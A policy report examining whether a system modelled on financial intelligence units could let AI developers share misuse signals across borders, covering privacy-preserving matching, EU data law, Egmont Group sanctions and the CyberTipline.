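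But a recipient can guess the original values. IPv4, the older and still common kind of network address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. An ordinary graphics card can easily make a billion guesses a second, so a recipient can hash every address in about four seconds and look up every entry on the list. Ten-digit telephone numbers would take ten seconds. Email addresses vary more, but anyone can start with the billions leaked in past data breaches. Geelhoed and Hoving point out that someone with a table of precomputed hashes could likewise recover names and dates of birth that a sender has hashed only once.

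The developers could mix a shared secret key into every hash. This would stop a thief who intercepts the list from hashing guesses to find a match, but it wouldn't stop the other developer, which needs the key to hash its own records.

### Two lists and two keys

Private set intersection solves this problem by giving each side a key that the other never sees. In a common version, applying the two keys in either order gives the same result.

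Suppose each developer has two addresses on its list, and a hash function turns each address into a small number. The ring's address becomes 5 on both lists. The US developer's other address becomes 7, and the Chinese developer's becomes 3. The US developer picks 3 as its secret key, and the Chinese developer picks 5. To lock a number, a developer raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder.

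1. The US developer locks its list. For the ring's address, 5 to the power of 3 is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Its other address becomes 21. It sends 10 and 21 to the Chinese developer.
2. The Chinese developer locks these numbers again with its own key, which gives 19 and 14. It sends them back in the same order.
3. The Chinese developer locks its own list, which gives 20 and 13, and sends these numbers in random order.
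4. The US developer locks them again with its key, which gives 19 and 12.

The number 19 now appears on both lists. The US developer knows that 19 came from the first address it sent, so it has found the ring. The method works because raising 5 to the power of 3 and then raising the result to the power of 5 gives the same answer as using the powers in the opposite order. With 23, anyone could try every possible key by hand, so real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits to prevent either side from working out the other's key.

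The US developer also learns how many addresses the Chinese developer has, but not what the unmatched one is. The Chinese developer sees only 10 and 21, which it can't unlock, and doesn't learn of the match unless the US developer tells it or the two repeat the procedure with their roles reversed.

The method needs little computing power, even for large lists. One processor core can lock very roughly 10,000 entries a second, so it could lock 50 million accounts in about an hour and a half.

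Matching records without moving them doesn't protect against a participant who lies about what is on its list. A developer under pressure from its government could add an exiled critic's email address to find out whether the critic uses the other service. Limiting the list's length would stop anyone from trying millions of addresses, but it wouldn't stop a few targeted ones. The participants would need an auditor who can check afterwards that each entry came from a real investigation.

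They could also load both lists into a sealed section of a chip, which compares them and releases only the matches. This is faster and can handle more complicated comparisons, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker, which may be awkward between American and Chinese companies. Developers may buy such hardware anyway to protect their AI models and data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts on what would most improve AI security. Respondents ranked better sharing of threat information and incidents second in importance, and this kind of hardware, as protection for models and data, fourth.

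### The filters used by FCInet and FIU.net

Dutch and British authorities started FCInet, a network of tax and financial crime investigators. It uses ma3tch, matching software that the Dutch justice ministry developed. FIU.net, the EU's channel for financial intelligence units, adopted the software before FCInet did.

An agency chooses which records to include, such as the names and birth dates of people it suspects of VAT fraud. The software puts the names and dates into a standard format, hashes them and merges the results into a compact file, the filter. The agency sends the filter to its chosen partners, who check which of their own suspects match it.

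Only the recipient of a filter learns of a match, unless it follows up with a formal request to the sender, which it should do before relying on the match. So an agency benefits mainly from the filters it receives rather than the one it sends. If the recipient knows that a filter contains only VAT fraud suspects, a match also reveals that the other country suspects the person of VAT fraud.

One technique ma3tch can use is the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each suspect, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the software changes the bits there to 1. To check a name, the recipient calculates its positions and looks at the bits there. If any of them is still 0, the person is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, the person is probably on it, but those 1s may come from other suspects' entries.

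### How many matches would be false?

The chance that a record matches by accident depends on the number of bits in the row (m), the number of entries (n) and the number of hash functions (k). It is approximately

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The term e^(−kn/m) is the chance that a given bit is still 0 once the filter is complete. With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7, so about 49.7% of the bits are 0 and 50.3% are 1. An accidental match occurs when all seven bits checked are 1, and the chance of that is about 0.503^7, or 0.8%.

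That sounds accurate, but suppose the Chinese developer screens 50 million accounts, of which 200 really belong to suspects on the US developer's list.

| Bits per entry | Hash functions | Chance of an accidental match | False matches in 50 million accounts | Share of all matches that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.8% | About 410,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.007% | About 3,400 | About 1 in 18 |
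| 30 | 21 | 0.00006% | About 28 | Nearly 9 in 10 |

The smallest filter's matches are almost useless. No developer could investigate 410,000 accounts to find 200 suspects, and closing them all would punish around 2,000 innocent customers for every suspect. The 20-bit filter would leave about 3,600 accounts to check, which a large team could manage.

The 30-bit filter produces far fewer accidental matches than the 10-bit filter and would still take up less than 40 kilobytes for 10,000 suspects, but it protects their privacy less. A recipient can test guesses against a filter just as it can against a list of hashes. If it tried every IPv4 address on the 10-bit filter, it would get about 35 million accidental matches, which would hide the real suspects well. The 30-bit filter would produce only about 2,400, too few to hide 10,000 suspects.

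Ma3tch adds these errors on purpose because they protect the people on the list. Geelhoed and Hoving give examples ranging from one accidental match in 1,000 checks to one in 7, with higher error rates for sensitive data. Such rates suit investigators who compare one set of suspects with another. At one in 1,000, an agency that checks 5,000 suspects can expect about five accidental matches, while a developer that screens 50 million accounts can expect about 50,000. For whole customer lists, private set intersection seems better because it produces practically no accidental matches and doesn't let the recipient test guesses in private.

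### Mexico's platform for banks

Mexican banks use a platform that finds matches and lets the banks discuss them afterwards. According to FATF, each bank keeps its records on its own systems and sends out only hashes of personal details about customers and employees it has flagged, along with agreed codes for the type of suspicion. The hashes and codes pass through a central node that can't read the records and keeps no copies. A bank can ask whether any other bank has flagged a prospective customer, or receive an alert when another bank flags one of its existing clients. The two banks can then exchange encrypted messages that only they can read.

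AI developers could copy this design fairly directly, with codes for fraud, malware and other misuse. Mexico reports a positive experience and credits the platform with overcoming distrust between competing banks. But the description comes from Mexico itself and includes no figures on matches, errors or crimes prevented. It also doesn't explain what stops a bank from guessing the details behind a hash. And because the platform covers employees, someone could lose a career in banking, as well as an account, over a mistaken entry.

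### Learning from data that stays put

Banks can use federated learning to find suspicious patterns, rather than suspects they have in common. Each bank trains a copy of the same AI model on its own transactions, then sends the changes in the model's settings, but not the transactions, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes from all the banks and sends back an improved model. The banks repeat this many times.

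Swift, the network that banks use to send payment messages, announced the results of one such trial with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions in September 2025. The joint model was twice as effective at spotting known fraud as a model trained on a single institution's data. This is encouraging, but real fraudsters adapt in ways that artificial data may not capture, and a bank would need to know how many legitimate payments the model would block.

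Developers could train a scam detector in the same way. It might help the Chinese developer recognise that the trading website's code is suspicious, but neither developer would learn from it that they share a customer.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it. A German bank could send an encrypted account number to a bank in another country, which would compute an encrypted answer without learning whom the question was about. FATF found only a few jurisdictions experimenting with this or with replacing names with codes. Governments are holding back for reasons including high cost, a shortage of skilled staff and suppliers, and doubts about speed and accuracy.

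### What a match can miss

The invented ring was easy to match because it gave both developers the same email address. New addresses are free, and a ring that registered a different one with each developer would escape every method of exact matching. Geelhoed and Hoving note that FCInet has the same weakness, since a suspect who uses a different alias in each country won't match.

The software can tolerate small differences, for example by treating "Jon" and "John" as the same name, but each allowance produces more false matches. Even an exact match can be wrong, because two people called Jan de Jong, a common Dutch name, may have the same date of birth. German police would have similar trouble comparing victims' names with names in the US developer's conversations, where there may be no date of birth to tell two people apart.

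Telephone numbers, payment cards and device details are harder for criminals to replace, so developers could match those too. But each extra type of identifier reveals more about innocent customers if something goes wrong.

Conversations are the hardest to match. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and the ring writes a different message to each victim. Developers can instead convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close two lists are. But close texts don't prove a common author, since an honest financial adviser and a scammer may both ask for a persuasive message about investment returns. Researchers have also reconstructed short texts from such numbers, so the numbers need encryption too, which makes each comparison much slower.

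Matching exact details from a conversation, such as a domain name or bank account number, is more practical. In the invented case, the trading site's domain name would be enough for a match, whatever the ring had written to its victims.

FATF reports four constraints on using these technologies across borders. Countries disagree on whether data without names still counts as personal. The tools may be immature or incompatible with one another, they support fewer kinds of analysis than open data would, and smaller partners may not be able to afford them. The first constraint could defeat the purpose of the tools, because if a masked list is still personal data, the developer needs a legal gateway before it looks for a match.

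### When is masked data still personal?

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that winds up failing banks. After dealing with the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing the names with random codes that only the agency could link to a person. Five complaints followed because the agency's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte.

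The court held that such data can be personal for one party and not for another. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could identify the writers. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the masking nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. If an organisation passes masked data to someone who has reasonable means of identifying the people, the data is personal for that recipient and indirectly for the sender.

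The agency still had to tell people which recipients might get their data. The court assessed that duty from the agency's perspective at the time of collection, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the court interprets these and the GDPR in the same way.

### Is sending a filter a transfer?

Suppose the French developer sends the US developer a filter containing its suspects' email addresses. Deloitte had nothing to check its codes against, but the US developer has millions of accounts and receives the filter to check them against it. On the court's reasoning, the filter is personal data for the US developer, at least where it produces a match, and sending it is a transfer under the GDPR.

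Lawyers disagree about whether ma3tch filters are personal data. In a 2013 paper on FIU.net, Balboni and Macenaite concluded that the filters are anonymous because an intruder couldn't reconstruct the names, so data protection duties don't apply. Geelhoed and Hoving reply that the partners, unlike an intruder, share the algorithms and use the system to recognise people. FCInet paid for their study, and their conclusion has some credibility because it made FCInet's work harder. But their team couldn't agree on whether a filter is personal data from the start or only once there is a match.

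The European Data Protection Board leans towards the stricter answer. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would treat data as personal if the sender is reasonably likely to pass it on and can't rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying someone. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and nobody handles the two separately, the whole dataset counts as personal. The French developer can't know in advance which entries will match, so it should probably assume the entire filter is covered. The guidelines are still a draft. Consultation on them closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

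With private set intersection, the answer may depend on who learns the result. In the worked example, the Chinese developer received the numbers 10 and 21 but had no key to check them against its accounts, so its position was much like Deloitte's. If the French developer took the US developer's role, its foreign partner would see only locked numbers. The French developer would learn of any match and could then send only the matching email address under the GDPR's ordinary conditions.

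This is probably the safest design for a European company, but the foreign partner may still be disclosing personal data under its own country's law, because it has to send its locked list to France, where the French developer can find matches in it. Locking the list makes no difference where the US bulk data rule or China's blocking rule applies.

A contractual promise not to look won't help much either, because the EDPB doesn't treat a ban in a contract as equal to a ban in law and accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also holds that a company processing data on a client's behalf must treat the data as personal if it is personal for the client. A European version of Mexico's central node would therefore be handling personal data if it worked on the banks' behalf, even though it couldn't read the data. Whichever method the French developer chose,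 it would be wise to tell users when they sign up that other AI developers may receive their data. A general notice like this wouldn't alert a particular suspect.

The law may change. The European Commission put its reading of the 2025 ruling into the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February 2026 after criticism from the privacy authorities, according to Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*. In October the Council agreed to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for masking it, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. If its version survives, clear masking standards could help developers more than a new definition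 would, because they could build a matching system to meet those standards.

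## How has trust in financial sharing broken down?

Matching software can hide records that don't match, but once two agencies find a match, they still have to exchange names, account details and suspicions. The sender then has to trust the recipient not to misuse them. Since 2017, officials have leaked financial intelligence to the press, a president has read some out on television, and governments have used anti-money-laundering laws against their critics. The Egmont Group has responded to some of these cases by cutting members off.

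### Joining the Egmont Group

Any country's FIU may apply to join the Egmont Group. The group's *Membership Applications* sets out eight steps. The applicant first sends English translations of its laws. Existing members volunteer as sponsors, advise the applicant for as long as necessary, and then visit it. They write an assessment that the applicant doesn't see. A working group can't recommend a candidate at the first session that considers it, so every application takes at least two sessions. The heads of the member FIUs make the final decision, and the new member commits to the group's charter in writing.

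The Egmont Group's revised charter (2025) requires each member to be fully operational, and willing and legally able to exchange information with all the others. The heads of the member FIUs decide by consensus, but a member can't block a decision if the chair thinks the group has dealt with its objection. Without this rule, a single ally could presumably protect an FIU from suspension.

The November 2025 revision added 18 requirements on independence, some of which were already in FATF's standards. An FIU inside a larger agency needs its own servers and premises. Governments must choose its head on merit and may dismiss them only for documented poor performance or breach of duty. The rules most relevant to political abuse are not yet fully enforceable, because existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply and can ask for more time. Until then, the group won't sanction them over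 the revised provisions if they can show they are making an effort.

### How the group handles a breach

The Egmont Group's *Support and Compliance Process* (2026) lists four ways a review of an FIU can begin: another member complains, the FIU reports a major change in its powers or structure, FATF or a regional body gives it weak ratings in an evaluation, or it neglects a basic duty such as paying its dues. A member with a complaint should first try to settle the matter directly with the FIU.

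The group then grades the rule by risk. Nearly all the rules on confidentiality are high-risk, while the rule against sending requests to long lists of countries is medium-risk. For a low-risk problem, the member gets an offer of help and the case is closed. For a high-risk problem, the member must agree to an action plan with deadlines, and an expert from another FIU monitors its progress. The heads consider sanctions only if the member is unwilling to act, can't commit to an acceptable plan or fails to carry it out on time.

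| Sanction | What it means |
|---|---|
| Warning | The member must correct the problem immediately |
| Warning of suspension | The member has one year to make concrete changes; promising a plan is not enough |
| Ban from meetings or training | The member may attend only to defend itself |
| Loss of network access | The member can't use the Egmont Secure Web until it has fixed the problem |
| Suspension | The member loses the network and all group activities, but still pays its dues |
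| Removal | Reserved for extreme cases in which the member shows no ability or will to change |

In an emergency, the chair can cut off an FIU's network access at once if there is solid evidence that it threatens the group's security. The heads must then confirm the decision.

This process gives a well-meaning FIU plenty of chances, but a wronged member can complain only if it finds out about the breach. The heads also decide whether to publish a sanction, so there may have been more suspensions than the public knows about.

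### Leaks in Nigeria and the United States

The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's financial intelligence unit (FIU) in July 2017. The Egmont Group (2017) said the FIU had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected suspicious transaction reports and information from abroad. It also wasn't clear how independent the FIU was from the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the law enforcement agency that housed it. Nairametrics' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* adds that the group had complained of constant leaks to the media.

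TheCable's *Buhari’s anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* warned that if Nigeria were expelled, it would lose intelligence from the group's 153 other members and find it harder to recover stolen money from abroad. The government had made fighting corruption one of its main promises.

Nigeria's parliament passed a law to make the FIU independent, and Egmont investigators visited the unit unannounced in September 2018. The Egmont Group (2018) lifted the suspension that month after concluding that the new law dealt with its concerns. Omolaoye (2018), in *Nigeria back as an active member of Egmont Group*, reported that the FIU was back on the secure network within days. TheCable had reported that Nigeria had until January 2018 to avoid expulsion, but the group evidently let that deadline pass. At the meeting that lifted Nigeria's suspension, the heads of the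 member FIUs suspended El Salvador's FIU because they could not be sure it was independent. El Salvador's FIU has since returned to the group.

The best-known leak came from the United States. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports covering about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. A senior adviser at FinCEN, the US FIU, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose such reports to a BuzzFeed journalist, and later received a six-month prison sentence.

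Legal independence would not have prevented this leak, because the adviser worked for the FIU and had a login. The reports contained suspicions about people no court had convicted, some of whom learned from the press that their bank had reported them. But the files also showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported, which the public had good reason to know. The files added to the pressure for a US law on company ownership, which Congress passed a few months later.

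The Egmont Group did not publicly sanction FinCEN. Treating it differently from Nigeria is defensible, since the US had prosecuted the leaker while Nigeria had ignored repeated complaints. A more cynical explanation is that few FIUs could do without access to American data.

### Governments that turn the system on their critics

In March 2021, the Egmont Group's chair publicly warned that some FIUs were allegedly using their powers to limit or coerce civil society groups. Such warnings are rare, and the chair did not name any country.

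In July 2020, Serbia's financial intelligence unit (FIU) asked banks for the account records of 37 organisations and 20 people, including human rights groups and investigative journalists. Serbian officials called the request routine, but UN human rights experts criticised it as a misuse of laws against terrorist financing. Before the January 2021 election in Uganda, the country's FIU had banks freeze the accounts of two leading civil society networks on suspicion of financing terrorism. The groups got their accounts back after the vote, but the freeze had already kept them from doing much of their work.

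Such cases are possible because an FIU can act on a suspicion long before anyone has to prove it. The same power that can stop a fraud ring from moving money within hours can also stop a charity from paying its election monitors on time. FATF's standards had made matters worse by encouraging governments to watch charities closely. In 2023, FATF revised them to call for measures aimed only at charities at risk of abuse by terrorists.

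Russia's financial intelligence unit (FIU), Rosfinmonitoring, keeps the official list of terrorists and extremists, whose accounts Russian banks must block. It added the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January 2022. In *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, Znotina, a former head of Latvia's FIU, called Rosfinmonitoring's requests to foreign FIUs "political" and said they targeted opponents. Znotina was well placed to know, but the claim appeared in a newspaper column, and other FIUs have not published the requests.

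The Egmont Group first took measures against Rosfinmonitoring in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units applies countermeasures against rosfinmonitoring* calls the measures "unprecedented". The group suspended Rosfinmonitoring in October 2023, after what Comsure Group's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* describes as a drawn-out technical process.

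The Egmont Group (2023) stated that Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's FIU, had severely eroded trust through its position on its government's actions and the way it had communicated. The official reasons concerned the war, not leaks or requests about dissidents, though members may have had other concerns.

Rosfinmonitoring replied that the suspension would halt some international investigations and that the agency would keep working with willing countries through other channels, TASS reported. The suspension therefore didn't end all exchange with Russia, and it couldn't retrieve anything that other FIUs had already sent.

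### Can prior consent stop a state from misusing what it has?

An FIU needs the sender's consent before it passes information on or uses it for a new purpose. Colombia tested this rule in September 2024, when President Gustavo Petro read out a confidential document on national television. The document suggested that the previous government had paid an Israeli company $11 million in cash for the phone spyware Pegasus, according to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*.

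The Rage's *Colombia Implicates Financial Intelligence Unit In Pegasus Scandal* reports that Petro also read out the sentence forbidding Colombia's FIU to share the contents without written consent from Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. He then said he was exempt because he was the president and did not maintain diplomatic relations with Israel.

Citing this "unauthorised disclosure", the Egmont Group cut Colombia's FIU, the UIAF, off from the secure network. This seems unfair to the FIU, since the country's president was responsible, but other members had no other way to protect their information. UIAF (2026) reported that it had completed an action plan for regaining access. Morales's *Colombia podrá volver a compartir inteligencia financiera con otros países* (2026) reports that the group reconnected it in October 2026, after two years. Petro had left office that August, and Noticias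 RCN's *Colombia vuelve a la red contra lavado de activos* (2026) reports that the FIU credited the reconnection to the new government's commitment to international standards. The preamble to the Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026) describes the Egmont charter and principles as binding on the FIU. That may help an official who wants to say no, though a future president could ignore it as Petro ignored the letter.

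So requiring prior consent cannot stop a government determined to misuse information. It makes clear to honest officials what they may do and gives the group a clear reason to punish a breach, but only if someone notices the breach. Petro spoke on live television, but a security service that learns where an exile keeps money has no need to tell anyone, and the FIU that supplied the account number may never find out.

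An FIU has more control before it answers, when it can still refuse the request or limit its consent. The Egmont Group also expects it to state in every reply who may see the information and what they may do with it. To use these powers well, an analyst has to recognise when a seemingly ordinary request about embezzlement is political. Searching the news for the suspect's name would be a sensible start.

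### Too many reports

Banks and FIUs also lose confidence in each other when reports pile up unread. US firms alone file more than 4.5 million suspicious activity reports a year. Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated about 10% of reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. In a 2018 survey by a US banking lobby group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports.

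These percentages probably understate the value of reports, because police can use a report without telling the bank, and an old report sometimes matters when the same name comes up years later. The banking lobby also wanted lighter rules. Still, it would be hard to argue that most reports produce results.

Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports, because a pointless report costs them almost nothing and missing a criminal can lead to an enormous fine. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay the US authorities roughly $3 billion over failures in its controls. Compliance staff therefore report doubtful cases to protect the bank, a practice the industry calls defensive filing.

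The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that raising fines can leave the authorities with less useful information. Suppose a bank files 100 reports, 10 of which point to real crimes. An FIU with time to read 200 reports finds all 10. After a large fine, the bank adds 900 weaker reports, 5 of which point to real crimes. The FIU still reads only 200, and if it picks them at random, it will find about 3 of the 15. FIUs use software to choose better, but the software relies on what the banks write. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which would discourage the weakest ones.

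In 2022 it emerged that Germany's FIU had a backlog of more than 100,000 reports, and the agency's head left that year. If the pensioner's bank in the invented case had filed its report then, the report might have sat unread while the ring found new victims.

AI could make defensive reporting worse. AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU and anti-money-laundering regulator, has warned banks about AI-written reports. Staff time used to limit how many defensive reports a bank could file. A language model can turn any automatic alert into a fluent page within seconds, and a weak suspicion will then read as well as a strong one. The same tools can help if an investigator uses them to gather account details and still decides whether to report the case.

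Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to file reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators clarified that banks don't have to write down their reasons for not filing one. This removes one small incentive to file just in case, but the large fines remain.

### FIU.net's missing legal basis

A sharing system can also run into legal trouble without any leak or abuse. Europol, the EU's police agency, took over FIU.net, the network that connects the EU's FIUs, in 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, decided that Europol was breaking the law by running it.

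Europol may process personal data only about certain groups of people, such as suspects, convicted criminals and witnesses. Suspicious transaction reports often concern people whom police haven't formally named as suspects, and a bank's suspicion doesn't make someone a suspect under criminal law. Europol therefore had no authority to handle these people's data, even as the network's technical administrator.

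The supervisor banned the processing but delayed the ban for a year, since switching the network off at once would have left the FIUs without their usual channel. Moving the network took longer than that, and the European Commission took it over in 2021. FIUs could keep exchanging information throughout, so the damage was mostly the years they spent finding a new host and rebuilding the system. A lawyer could have raised the question before Europol took the network over, when resolving it would have taken much less work.

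### Customers who lose their accounts

Sharing can harm customers even when everyone follows the rules. Some banks have responded to an alert from a partnership with the authorities by closing the customer's account instead of managing the risk. FATF reports examples of this de-risking from partnerships modelled on the UK's JMLIT+, and the UK also described cases that began with information from abroad.

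Closing the account, which may look like the safe choice for the bank, can cause harm whether or not the customer is guilty. A guilty customer moves the money to a bank or payment service that knows less about them, and police lose sight of an account they may have been watching. The rules on tipping off may keep the bank from explaining itself, which leaves an innocent customer little chance to correct the mistake. In the invented case, the Japanese student might lose an account that criminals had taken over.

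Singapore has given its banks guidance on proportionate responses and set up a working group on how to keep higher-risk customers without unnecessary closures. The UK authorities follow up with banks to encourage balanced account reviews. South Africa encourages banks to consult investigators before acting on information from its partnership. South Africa's approach addresses the problem most directly, because an investigator can ask the bank to leave an account open for a while. But it helps the police more than innocent customers, because investigators have no particular reason to defend someone who is no longer relevant to their investigation.

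FATF reports that the South African practice has helped maintain trust between banks and authorities. FATF doesn't give account closure rates from before and after any of these measures, so it isn't known whether fewer customers now lose their accounts.

### What helps partners trust each other?

Giving feedback is the best-supported way to encourage sharing. Governments told FATF that companies have less reason to share when they hear little or nothing back, and Berkovic described the same problem among US banks whose questions go unanswered. Chinese Taipei formally thanks companies and staff for good contributions to its platform and informs their supervisors. This costs almost nothing, although nobody seems to have measured how much it improves the reports.

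The suspensions are probably better evidence about reciprocity than any survey. Nigeria changed its law and Colombia completed an action plan after losing access to other countries' information. Other political changes were under way in both countries, so the suspensions may not be the only cause. The threat of suspension also works only on a government that wants what it would lose, and Russia did not give way.

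Australia's partnership uses tiered access, so a company can take part without the security clearance needed for the most sensitive material. South Africa and the UK keep audit trails of who opened a file and when. Both practices make sense after the FinCEN Files, because restricting what employees can open limits what they can leak, and an audit trail helps investigators find the source. But FATF, which describes these arrangements, doesn't compare leaks in partnerships with and without them.

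The figures that partnerships supply also need checking. Austria told FATF that a new working group had almost doubled its results in six months. Freezing orders did rise, from 117 in all of 2025 to 181 by June 2026. However, the published value of confiscation orders fell from €186 million to €18.2 million, although one of those amounts may be a misprint.

Cybersecurity teams often attach a handling label to the information they share. The most common set of labels is the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams.

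| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels save time because recipients know immediately what they may do with the information and need to ask only about exceptions. If the US developer marked the fraud ring's email address Amber+Strict, the Chinese developer's investigators could search for it but not forward it to another company. Security teams around the world use the protocol, which suggests they find it practical, but there is little evidence on how often recipients obey it. The labels don't encrypt anything and have no legal force of their own. Petro revealed the secret despite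 a plainly worded written restriction, which he also read out.

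## Would a system modelled on financial intelligence units work for AI?

Financial intelligence units have shared suspicions for about thirty years despite leaks, backlogs and political abuse, so a similar system for AI could be useful even if it were imperfect. Whether it would work depends mostly on how closely AI misuse resembles money laundering.

### What AI developers and banks have in common

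Developers, like banks, see evidence that the police can't easily get anywhere else. Criminals also switch between developers as they do between banks. De Mello Barreto points out that someone banned by one developer can move to another, or use several models at once to avoid detection. A central body that compares developers' reports could notice this when no single company can.

Banks and AI developers also both act before anyone has proved a crime. A bank can report a payment because it looks suspicious, and a developer can close an account on evidence no court has tested. But developers have nowhere to send a suspicion that is too weak to take to the police, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

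National agencies could also vouch for one another. A detective in Munich who gets an email from a foreign AI company has to work out whether it is genuine, and the company has to do the same with an email from the detective. If each country had one reporting unit, a developer would only need to know the unit in its own country, and the units would know each other. A warning like the one about the Medicare site would then not have to go to a public inbox.

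### Where AI is different

Payment records show who paid whom, when and how much, but a chatbot conversation can reveal an illness or an affair, sometimes someone other than the user's. A leak from an AI reporting unit could therefore do more harm than the FinCEN Files did, and a government looking for critics would find much more in the unit's records.

Anti-money-laundering law also relies on a list of crimes. FATF sets out the categories of offence that countries must cover, so two FIUs can usually agree that a case is their business. AI has no such list. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early warning system for the US, and many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague. They expect vague definitions to make companies report too much if they fear liability and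 too little if they fear their reports won't be legally protected.

Vagueness matters less for ordinary misuse, because fraud and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, with or without AI. A new system could start with those. But governments would soon want to add other offences, such as extremism, which Russia and Germany would define differently.

Reciprocity would be harder too. Nearly every country has banks, so nearly every FIU has information to share and would lose access to useful information if it were suspended. Most of the largest AI developers are in the US or China. An American unit would send far more than it received, while a country with many victims and no large developer could offer little except complaints and payment records. The other members would also find it hard to suspend the US, since they would depend on its reports.

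Criminals with suitable hardware can also avoid AI companies by downloading an openly released model and running it privately, where no company sees the prompts. Cash similarly lets launderers avoid banks, but they usually want to get it into a bank eventually, whereas a scam message written on a criminal's own computer never has to pass through an AI company. De Mello Barreto adds that developers may move to models that run on users' devices or work on encrypted text. They then couldn't report their customers' misuse even if the law required it.

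Finally, an AI developer filing an incident report may be reporting on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reputational damage and legal liability among the reasons a developer might withhold information. It also warns that requiring developers to disclose safety test results could lead some to test less rigorously.

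In finance, a bank's own failings are mainly a matter for its supervisor rather than the financial intelligence unit. Governments could divide the work the same way for AI, with misuse signals going to a reporting unit and incident reports to a regulator. But a report about a user who got past a model's safeguards is also evidence that the safeguards failed, so developers might still hesitate to file it.

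### The CyberTipline

American technology companies already file millions of reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that reach foreign police. They file them through the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private US non-profit, has run since 1998.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly as many as the 22.6 million suspicious transaction reports that all Egmont members received in 2024. All but about 170,000 came from companies. Users outside the US accounted for 77% of the total, or roughly 16 million, and users in the US for 9%, while the origin of the other 14% was unknown. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, and INTERPOL helps it reach some countries where it has no direct contact.

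FIUs, by comparison, made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to foreign authorities in 2024. The two figures measure different things, since an FIU may have analysed a case before disclosing it, while a CyberTipline report may concern another copy of a widely shared image. Only 48% of the images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Still, the CyberTipline shows that a country where most of the companies are based can send reports to police around the world without getting much in return.

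Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, but has no duty to look for such material. NCMEC must then make the report available to at least one law enforcement agency. A foreign agency qualifies if the US attorney general has designated it, or if it investigates such crimes and has an established relationship with the FBI, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement or INTERPOL. The provisions on foreign agencies remain in the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

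The law also lets police disclose a report only to certain people, such as prosecutors, the defendant's lawyers, or anyone a court names. This resembles the FIUs' prior-consent rule, except that Congress decided in advance who may see the information. But an American statute is difficult to enforce against a police force abroad, and NCMEC's only equivalent of suspension from the Egmont Group is to stop sending reports.

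In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A legal duty can evidently change what companies report, but it doesn't guarantee useful reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) relays NCMEC's complaint that police could not pursue many of the nearly 1.2 million reports Meta filed on enticement and trafficking.

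AI companies filed some of the least usable reports. Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in AI training data, and police could not act on any of them because they contained no location or suspect. NCMEC could at first do little with over 90% of xAI's reports. After NCMEC complained to X, xAI's sister company, xAI resubmitted them all with more information about users. Across the industry, more than 10% of reports had too little detail for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened, so it could not send them to any particular country.

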